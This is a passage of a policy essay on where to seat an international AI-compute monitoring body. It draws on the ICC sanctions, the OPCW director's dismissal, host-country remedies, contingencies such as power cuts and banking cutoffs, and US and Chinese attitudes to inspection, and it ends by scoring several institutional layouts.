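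The Commission hasn't used the blocking statute. On 23 October the court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, complained that a "lack of clarity" from Brussels was leaving companies uncertain, according to Faggionato (2026), in *A top ICC official urges the European Commission to act*. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026) reported that the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort in November. By 4 December the Commission had published a notice for European companies serving the court, but Commissioner Michael McGrath still wouldn't say whether it would activate the statute, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*.

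One argument for waiting is that talks might succeed and using the statute might end them. But Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, argues that the Commission should act before the American licence expires, on 7 April 2027 according to Anadolu Ajansı. In 2018 the Commission adopted its changes on 6 June and they took effect on 7 August. At that pace, it would have to act by early February 2027 for changes to take effect before the licence expires.

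Three of the court's judges are also suing the US government over the sanctions against them and the underlying order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. A ruling was still pending in early November, according to Balouziyeh (2026), in *[R]evolution or Devolution for International Criminal Justice?*.

On 7 December the court's 125 members unanimously agreed to create a contact group of up to 11 states, including the Netherlands, to seek an end to the sanctions. The group can't make decisions for the other members. The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026) reported that the members didn't adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate leaders. It added that in November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents had all called for the court to lose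 jurisdiction over sitting heads of state.

Even so, the threat had some effect months before the deadline. According to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026), several diplomats said privately before the meeting that the members could clarify the court's jurisdiction over leaders of non-member states. An AI body's members might likewise start discussing which data centres not to monitor before any accounts were frozen.

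### How the chemical weapons inspectorate lost its director

A powerful member can also remove the person in charge. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1997, and its members reappointed him without opposition in 2000. In early 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, demanded that he resign, alleging mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors there while Washington was preparing its case for war.

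An American motion of no confidence failed in the organisation's Executive Council in March. The United States then called for a special conference of all members, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The Dutch headquarters agreement was irrelevant, since no host official had done anything wrong.

Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which set the dismissal aside in July 2003. It reasoned that letting member states end a fixed term at will would destroy the independence of the office. It awarded Bustani the remaining salary and €50,000 in moral damages. By then a successor had been in office for about a year, and American forces had invaded Iraq. The ruling may make governments more careful, but it didn't return Bustani to office.

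The MIRI draft would make such a removal easier to justify, because it lets the Executive Council recall the Director-General at any time. The Council decides by consensus, so apparently neither the United States nor China could do this alone, but they could do it together, for example if the Director-General had found breaches by both. A treaty could allow dismissal only for serious misconduct and only after a tribunal had ruled, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days for the ruling.

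### How quickly can an organisation leave?

An organisation that distrusts its host may want to move, but it can't leave at will. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1980 advisory opinion on the World Health Organization's (WHO) 1951 agreement with Egypt. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, the WHO's Arab members wanted to move its regional office from Alexandria to Amman, in Jordan. Egypt relied on a clause in the agreement that required up to a year of negotiations and then two years' notice. Others doubted that the clause covered moving the office.

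The court held that an organisation and its host have a general duty to cooperate in good faith, but it didn't settle what the clause meant. The two sides must consult each other on whether and how to move the office. If the organisation decides to go, they must negotiate an orderly transfer that does as little harm as possible to its work and to the host's interests. Whichever side wants the move must give the other reasonable notice. The court set no period for this, because the time needed depends on the case. The office stayed in Alexandria and later moved to Cairo.

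These duties protect a monitoring body as well as its host, because the host couldn't lawfully expel the body overnight. But they could also trap the body in a hostile country for years. Its headquarters agreement should therefore define reasonable notice and let the body move people, files and computing work elsewhere immediately if the host cuts off power or blocks entry. Such a move needn't change the body's legal seat, just as the General Assembly didn't need to end its agreement with the United States to meet in Geneva.

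### Which remedies are fast, and which have force?

| Remedy | Speed | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitration | Never began in 1988; naming the tribunal alone can take over six months under the IAEA's agreement with Austria | Binding on the host, but arbitrators have no police |
| Advisory opinion | 55 days in 1988; seven months in 1980 | Not binding unless a treaty makes it so |
| Blocking law | About two months in 2018 | Threatens companies with fines and damages; weak with banks |
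| Reserve fund | Immediate, if the money is out of the other side's reach | Buys time |
| Independent suppliers | Immediate if already under contract; otherwise months or years | Strong if the supplier has no business with the power concerned |
| Second site | Hours or days if staff and equipment are already there | Strong against the host, weak against sanctions |
| Relocation | 17 days for a debate in 1988; probably years for a data centre | Ends the host's control, but not an outside power's |

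A monitoring body would not automatically have the right to ask for an advisory opinion. Under the UN Charter, only UN organs and specialised agencies with the General Assembly's permission can request one, along with the IAEA, which has its own authorisation. An AI body outside the UN system might have to persuade the Assembly to ask on its behalf.

The criminal court has tried to build both reserves and independence. In 2025 it paid its staff's salaries for the rest of the year in advance. In September 2026 it decided to stop using all information systems from companies under American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки* (2026), a Russian technology news report. Ten days later CNews reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, had ended its contracts with the court. So being based in Europe doesn't make a supplier independent. The monitoring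 body would have to check where a supplier's customers, lenders and equipment come from, or run more of its systems itself.

A second site works best in a different country with a different electricity grid, and preferably outside the first host's customs and sanctions rules. Vienna and Geneva would make a reasonable pair, but having sites in both would give little protection against American sanctions, since banks in both cities need dollars and both sites would need Nvidia's chips. A full copy of the computing facility would need another 10,000 H100s, which would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices. A site with 1,000 chips would cost a tenth of that and could still finish urgent reruns, but more slowly.

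Small organisations have moved quickly in emergencies. In August 1940, with the Axis surrounding Switzerland, the International Labour Organization sent a core staff of a few dozen from Geneva to Montreal and kept working there through the war. An AI body could move its lawyers and analysts this way, but not its chips.

### A visa ban

Suppose the monitoring body sits in Vienna and its governing board, which is wider than the one in the MIRI draft, decides by majority vote. Ten days before a close vote on a challenge inspection, Austria refuses visas to three delegations that support the inspection. An arbitrator or the International Court of Justice would rule long after the vote. Even if the body moved the meeting as quickly as the UN did in 1988, the delegations would meet a week too late.

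Delegates who were refused visas could still vote in time if the board had already adopted a rule allowing remote voting. In 2025 the General Assembly took three weeks to approve one video speech. The delegates would also have to read the confidential evidence, so the body should keep secure rooms for them at its second site. The vote should go ahead on the planned date. Otherwise a state that opposed the inspection could delay the vote by applying late for its own visas and then claiming that its delegates had been banned.

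Members could reduce the risk further by keeping a diplomat with full voting powers in Vienna. A host would then have to expel someone to change the vote, a more serious step than leaving an application unanswered. The ban would do more lasting harm to new inspectors, who could start work at the second site only if that country allowed the body to employ them there.

### A power cut

If the electricity supply to the body's 10-megawatt computing facility stopped completely, batteries would have to take over at once, and generators within a minute or so. At full power the facility uses 240,000 kilowatt-hours a day. A large diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the generators would burn about 60,000 litres a day. Three days' fuel would fill about six tanker lorries.

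The fuel should last until an arbitrator ruled, if the headquarters agreement contained a 72-hour arbitration procedure. If the body saved its reruns and cut its power use to 2 megawatts, the same fuel would last 15 days, and it could use that time to move urgent work to the second site. But some of the code might belong to companies that had agreed to show it only in Vienna, so the body would need their consent in advance to move it.

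A host that ignored the arbitrator could also block fuel deliveries. After 15 days the cameras and locks would fail, and only the copy of the archive held abroad would be safe. The body would then have good reason to use its right to move in an emergency. By that point the country would probably have ruined its reputation as a host, which may be the best reason to think few governments would go so far.

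### A banking cutoff

In the third case, the United States withdraws from the treaty, sanctions the monitoring body and stops paying its dues. Suppose the body spends €10 million a month, and the United States and China had each paid half. A reserve of €60 million would cover the American share for a year. But if the reserve were in dollars or at an American bank, the sanctions would freeze it on the first day. The body should hold it in euros or Swiss francs, ideally at the host's central bank under an agreement made in advance.

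The reserve would cover salaries, but employees' banks might close their accounts, as has happened to some officials of the International Criminal Court. A host could require a state-owned bank to serve them. If the host were in the EU, the Blocking Statute might protect local electricity and fuel contracts after about two months. An advisory opinion might embarrass the US government, but it wouldn't compel a New York bank to release a payment.

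Replacement chips would be harder to get than money. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, 10,000 chips would have about 900 such failures a year, though a restart fixes some of them. A stock of 500 spares, costing around $16 million, should keep the facility running at nearly full capacity for at least six months. After that, the facility would gradually slow down unless the body could buy chips the United States didn't control.

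## Would the United States and China trust the arrangement?

Neither the United States nor China appears to have said that it would admit AI inspectors, so nobody can be sure which arrangement they would trust. The best evidence is how they have treated other inspectors. Both have let foreign inspectors into sensitive plants under treaties they chose to join, but they have also fought international courts and tribunals that claimed authority over them without their consent.

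### Which fears depend on the location

Some of the fears a government might have about a monitoring body depend on where the body sits. The host might favour a rival, help the rival's spies or refuse visas to delegates, and someone might put pressure on the body through local banks and suppliers. China would worry about all of this much more if the seat were in Virginia than if it were in Vienna.

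A hidden project could break the MIRI draft's training limit in about a month with a thousand H100s, which would need only about a megawatt of power. If China hid such a cluster in a factory, basing the inspectors in Geneva rather than Vienna would not make it easier to find.

The body's location doesn't help much against disloyal inspectors either. An inspector who secretly works for a government learns the most valuable secrets inside the data centre and can leave with some of them memorised. If the body found a breach, other governments would still have to decide what to do about a nuclear-armed state that refused to stop.

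Blocked access is partly a matter of location, since a good seat keeps the headquarters open but not the data centres abroad.

### What the two governments have said

The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes in the General Assembly against appointing a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which can review research but can't inspect anything. At a UN meeting in July, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, TNW reported.

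The Trump administration seems less hostile to verification in general. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump proposed using AI to help check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. His proposal would use AI for inspections, though, and wouldn't open any American laboratory to inspectors.

The administration is also willing to talk to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked for more transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews,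 2026) quotes both official texts, which use different names for the subject. The American text says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text says "AI".

Just after the summit, Trump told reporters he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI because the United States was ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Inspections would expose far more of each country's AI work than a hotline does.

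On 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump promised to block regulation that would stifle AI, but added that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. Reports differ on whether he opposed "robust" regulation, as in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), or "globalist" regulation, as in Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). Opposition to "globalist" regulation would be aimed at international bodies, whereas opposition to "robust" regulation would also cover domestic rules.

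Xi Jinping has sounded much more favourable. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged AI safeguards at the White House in September. In Shenzhen he asked the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of that meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Bessent had expected the next round of talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems. China's public summary of the plan didn't list them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

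Xi's speeches would fit a standards body or an annual conference as well as an inspectorate, so they don't show that China supports inspections. Trump's speeches seem to leave more room for a deal between two governments than for a UN agency. These are inferences, and either leader could change course quickly.

### What each side suspects

American officials worry most about theft. In a White House memo, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A single leak of training methods could erase much of a lead that short. Scher and colleagues concede that verification would risk leaking sensitive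 information.

China has reason to suspect that Washington wants inspections for its own purposes. Former American officials have argued that talks on AI safety give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). A Chinese official who read that would expect inspectors inside the data centres to spy even more. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the US administration wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected further American controls.

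Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Under the MIRI draft, the United States would also receive China's chip register, which American officials could use to trace chips smuggled past their export controls and punish the sellers. No choice of city would remove China's fear of such enforcement, but the treaty could do so by forbidding members to use declarations for export enforcement, perhaps with an amnesty for chips declared in the first 120 days.

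*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts still see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. A monitoring body could likewise begin with power readings and chip counts before anyone asked for code.

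### What the United States has accepted and resented

The United States has let its main rival's inspectors onto its own territory for long periods. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 Soviet inspectors at a time lived near a rocket factory in Magna, Utah, while Americans lived near one at Votkinsk, west of the Urals. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The two countries had carried out 328 by March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the inspections.

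These treaties suited the United States for reasons that would also apply to AI. Each side gave the other the same access, and the Senate had approved the terms. American officials also saw the evidence themselves instead of relying on an international staff. But nuclear inspectors counted missiles and warheads, and didn't need to learn how to build them. An AI inspector who watched a training run closely enough to check it might learn methods worth copying.

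The United States distrusts many international organisations, but not all. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 of them, including the UN climate convention and the renewable energy agency in Abu Dhabi. The list didn't include the IAEA or the chemical weapons inspectorate. Both check on countries that the United States worries about, and Congress had set conditions on chemical weapons inspections on US soil.

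The United States is most hostile to the International Criminal Court. A 2002 law, the American Service-Members' Protection Act, bans most cooperation with the court and forbids its agents to investigate on American soil. The law also authorises the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans whom the court detains, which earned it the nickname "the Hague Invasion Act".

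The nickname is misleading, because Congress objected to the court's power to try Americans even though the United States had not joined, not to its location in The Hague. It would have had the same objection to a court in Geneva. The United States belongs to the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague and has arbitrated claims with Iran at a tribunal there since 1981. The Dutch government had also done nothing in particular to offend the United States.

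An AI body that the United States had refused to join could face the same objection. The objection would be weaker if the United States had joined and could leave, so American negotiators would probably care more about the withdrawal clause and the rules for starting an inspection than about which city hosts the body.

### What China has accepted and resented

China has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since the treaty took effect in 1997. It declared former weapons production facilities and has received hundreds of inspections, mostly at ordinary chemical plants. The treaty also supports a Chinese claim against Japan that has no equivalent in AI. Japanese forces abandoned large numbers of chemical munitions in China during the Second World War, and the inspectors verify that Japan is destroying them.

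Routine inspections seem to bother China less than inspections that start with an American accusation. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before Saudi officials searched it at Dammam with American advisers. They found none of the chemicals, and the United States declined to apologise.

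When states negotiated the test-ban treaty soon afterwards, China argued that inspections shouldn't be based on spy agencies' information and wanted each one to require approval by a large majority. It would probably take the same view of challenge inspections of its data centres.

China's best-known dispute with an international tribunal concerns the South China Sea. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had joined. China refused to take part, so the president of another court, a Japanese judge, appointed the arbitrator China could have chosen, along with three others. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights across most of the sea, and China called the award null and void.

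The tribunal held its hearings in The Hague, but China objected to compulsory arbitration and the choice of arbitrators, not to the location. It remained a member of the chemical weapons inspectorate, which is also in The Hague. An AI body could face the same objection in disputes with the states it inspects. China might accept arbitration between the body and its host country, since China wouldn't be a party, and still refuse to let arbitrators decide whether inspectors may enter a Chinese laboratory.

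China has a more direct complaint against the Dutch government. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and in 2023 and 2024, after American pressure, it extended its licensing rules to many older ones.

The dispute over Nexperia was sharper. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The minister feared that Nexperia's chief executive was moving technology and production abroad. Days later, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, and carmakers began to run short of parts. The minister suspended the order in November, but the court's measures stayed in place. Court papers showed that American officials had earlier pressed the Dutch about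 the chief executive.

A headquarters agreement would stop the Dutch government from taking over an international organisation in this way. But the case would still make it harder for China to accept The Hague or Rotterdam, because the dispute is about chips and how susceptible the Dutch government is to American pressure. China has no grievance this large against Austria or Switzerland, which would host a body in Vienna or Geneva.

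China also wants to host more international organisations. Besides the AI organisation in Shanghai and the Xiamen bid, it gained the International Organization for Mediation, which opened in Hong Kong in October 2025 and handles only disputes that both sides agree to bring. If China let another country host an inspectorate, it would probably expect something in return, such as a regional office or a senior post.

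### One neutral seat, with or without local offices

The simplest layout keeps the body's staff and archive in one neutral city and sends teams out from there. The host country has less reason to interfere than the United States or China, and other states get findings from an organisation that neither power owns. But the archive attracts spies from both powers, and China would still worry about American pressure on the host's banks.

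Adding an office in the United States and another in China would mean inspectors were already in the country when an alarm went off and would not have to wait for visas. Sensitive code could also stay in the country it came from. The office in China would mostly hold Chinese files, so Chinese spies would learn little about American companies from it. The IAEA's safeguards offices in Tokyo and Toronto, which let inspectors live near the plants they visit, are a modest precedent.

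However, the inspected government could watch the office. If four inspectors suddenly booked a train to Guizhou, Chinese security officials might guess which site they suspected. The office should therefore make frequent trips to randomly chosen sites, so that officials can infer little from any one trip, and keep its list of suspected sites at the neutral seat. A government could also close the office in a crisis, but that would almost certainly alarm other governments.

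### A commission that meets in a third country

Washington and Moscow managed most of their arms treaties without an international organisation. Instead, delegations from the two governments met in commissions to settle questions about inspections and data. The first was the Standing Consultative Commission of 1972, and each later treaty had a successor commission. New START's commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year, usually in Geneva. It had no inspectors, because each government employed its own and kept its own files. The commission could act only if both delegations agreed.

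This gave Switzerland very little power over the arrangement. It supplied a meeting place and let the delegations in, but there was no archive it could search or electricity supply it could cut off. An outside government couldn't freeze the commission's bank account either.

The events of 2022 show that this layout makes it easy to change cities, but that a new city can't repair the relationship between the parties. That August, Russia suspended New START inspections, complaining that Western sanctions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. Switzerland had joined the EU's sanctions, and Russia reportedly no longer considered Geneva neutral, so the two sides agreed to meet in Cairo in late November. Russia then called off the meeting and suspended the treaty the following February. New START expired in February 2026.

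A commission also can't force anyone to comply. In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited it. The Americans raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, but the Soviet government insisted that the radar tracked satellites. It admitted the breach only in 1989, and a six-year delay would be far too long for an illegal training run.

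A US-China commission would be the easiest option to start because it could build on the dialogue the two governments have already agreed on. But either government could easily stop it, much as China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

### The inspectorate that Brazil and Argentina share

Brazil and Argentina ran rival nuclear programmes until the 1980s, and neither would accept full IAEA inspection. In 1991 they created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, based in Rio de Janeiro. Argentina thus accepted an inspectorate on its rival's territory, which countries rarely do.

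Brazil and Argentina made the seat acceptable by dividing nearly everything else equally. A commission with two members from each country governs the agency, so neither can outvote the other. The top two officials in its secretariat are a Brazilian and an Argentine, who alternate as secretary each year. The two governments split the budget equally.

Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Most work for their own country's nuclear authorities and join the agency only for a mission, during which they answer to the agency alone. Inspecting the other country's plants gives them a reason to look hard. The arrangement also discourages abuse, because a country that mistreats visiting inspectors can expect the same treatment for its own.

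The Brazilian-Argentine agency had two advantages that an American-Chinese version would lack. First, Brazil and Argentina had begun to reconcile before the agency existed, and their presidents visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. Second, under a four-party agreement that took effect in 1994, the IAEA inspects alongside the joint agency and reaches its own conclusions, which reassures other countries that the two neighbours aren't hiding something together.

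Brazil and Argentina also posed little threat to each other's nuclear industries. Even so, in 2004 Brazil quarrelled with the IAEA over panels that hid its centrifuges at Resende from inspectors. An American AI laboratory would hide much more from Chinese inspectors.

The seat would be the worst part of the model to copy for AI. If the body were in San Francisco, China's half of the staff would need American visas and would live under American surveillance. Alternating the top post wouldn't stop the host from tapping a Chinese secretary's telephone. But dividing posts equally and having each country's inspectors check the other would work just as well from Vienna.

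### Scoring the layouts

The scores below are rough judgments. A 0 means a layout leaves the fear largely unchanged, a 1 means it reduces the fear, and a 2 means it mostly removes it. Each cell gives the American score first and the Chinese score second. The last column is for a seat in the United States, and a seat in China would roughly reverse its scores.

| Fear | Neutral seat | Neutral seat with two offices | Commission in a third country | Joint inspectorate in the US |
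| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased host | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 |
| Spying at the seat | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 |
| Blocked access | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Coercion | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 |
| Hidden projects | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Disloyal inspectors | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Weak enforcement | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | 7 / 5 | 9 / 7 | 8 / 8 | 9 / 2 |

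Either power can refuse to join, so the lower score in each column matters more than the sum. The commission ranks first by that measure with 8, followed by the neutral seat with two offices at 7. The joint inspectorate ranks last because China would have much to fear from the host.

The commission's lead depends on the coercion row, where China gets 0 under a neutral seat because American sanctions could cut the body off from dollars and chips. If the treaty banned sanctions against the body and the body held its reserves in Swiss francs, that score might rise to 1, and the two layouts would tie. The table also leaves out all other countries, which would want independent findings that a bilateral commission couldn't give them.

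The layouts can be combined. The two powers could start with a commission that exchanges chip declarations, then create a small staff in Vienna or Geneva once they had something for it to check. The commission could keep handling disputes that neither government would refer to an international staff.

### Why votes, staff and money may matter more than the address

The rules for approving an inspection can matter far more than the choice between acceptable host cities such as Vienna and Geneva. In the chemical weapons inspectorate, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state can't vote, so it needs 31 other governments to vote no. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour on a council of 51, so 22 members, possibly including the suspected state, could block it by abstaining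 or voting no. Under the MIRI draft, one objection from the United States or China is enough to block an inspection.

Staff have less visible forms of power, such as deciding which odd power-meter readings deserve a second look and who goes to investigate. If one country's citizens held most of those jobs, its rival would doubt the results even if the office were in Switzerland. The body could borrow the Brazilian-Argentine rule and have an American and a Chinese official alternate as head of inspections, each serving as the other's deputy. Most inspectors should come from other countries, because otherwise every disputed finding would split the staff in half.

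A country can weaken an inspectorate by withholding money, wherever it is based. From 2001 the United States, the largest contributor to the test-ban commission in Vienna, stopped paying for the commission's preparations for on-site inspections but continued to fund the sensors that detect explosions. An AI treaty could prevent this by forbidding members to earmark their dues and limiting any one country's share to a quarter of the budget. The United States and China would then pay at most half between them, instead of all of it as in the MIRI draft.

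When Argentina and Brazil set up a joint nuclear inspection agency in 1991, Argentina accepted a headquarters in its rival's country in return for half the votes and half the senior posts. This is the best evidence for putting control of a monitoring body ahead of its location. Argentina would have been worse off with an office in neutral Geneva that Brazil staffed and paid for.

But Argentina didn't expect Brazil to freeze the agency's bank account or search its files. China could expect the United States to do both, and American officials would fear that China would at least search the files. An acceptable location is still a minimum condition, because neither power is likely to put its secrets in the other's territory in exchange for votes. Once both have accepted a city, though, their negotiators would do better to use their remaining concessions to bargain over who can stop an inspection.
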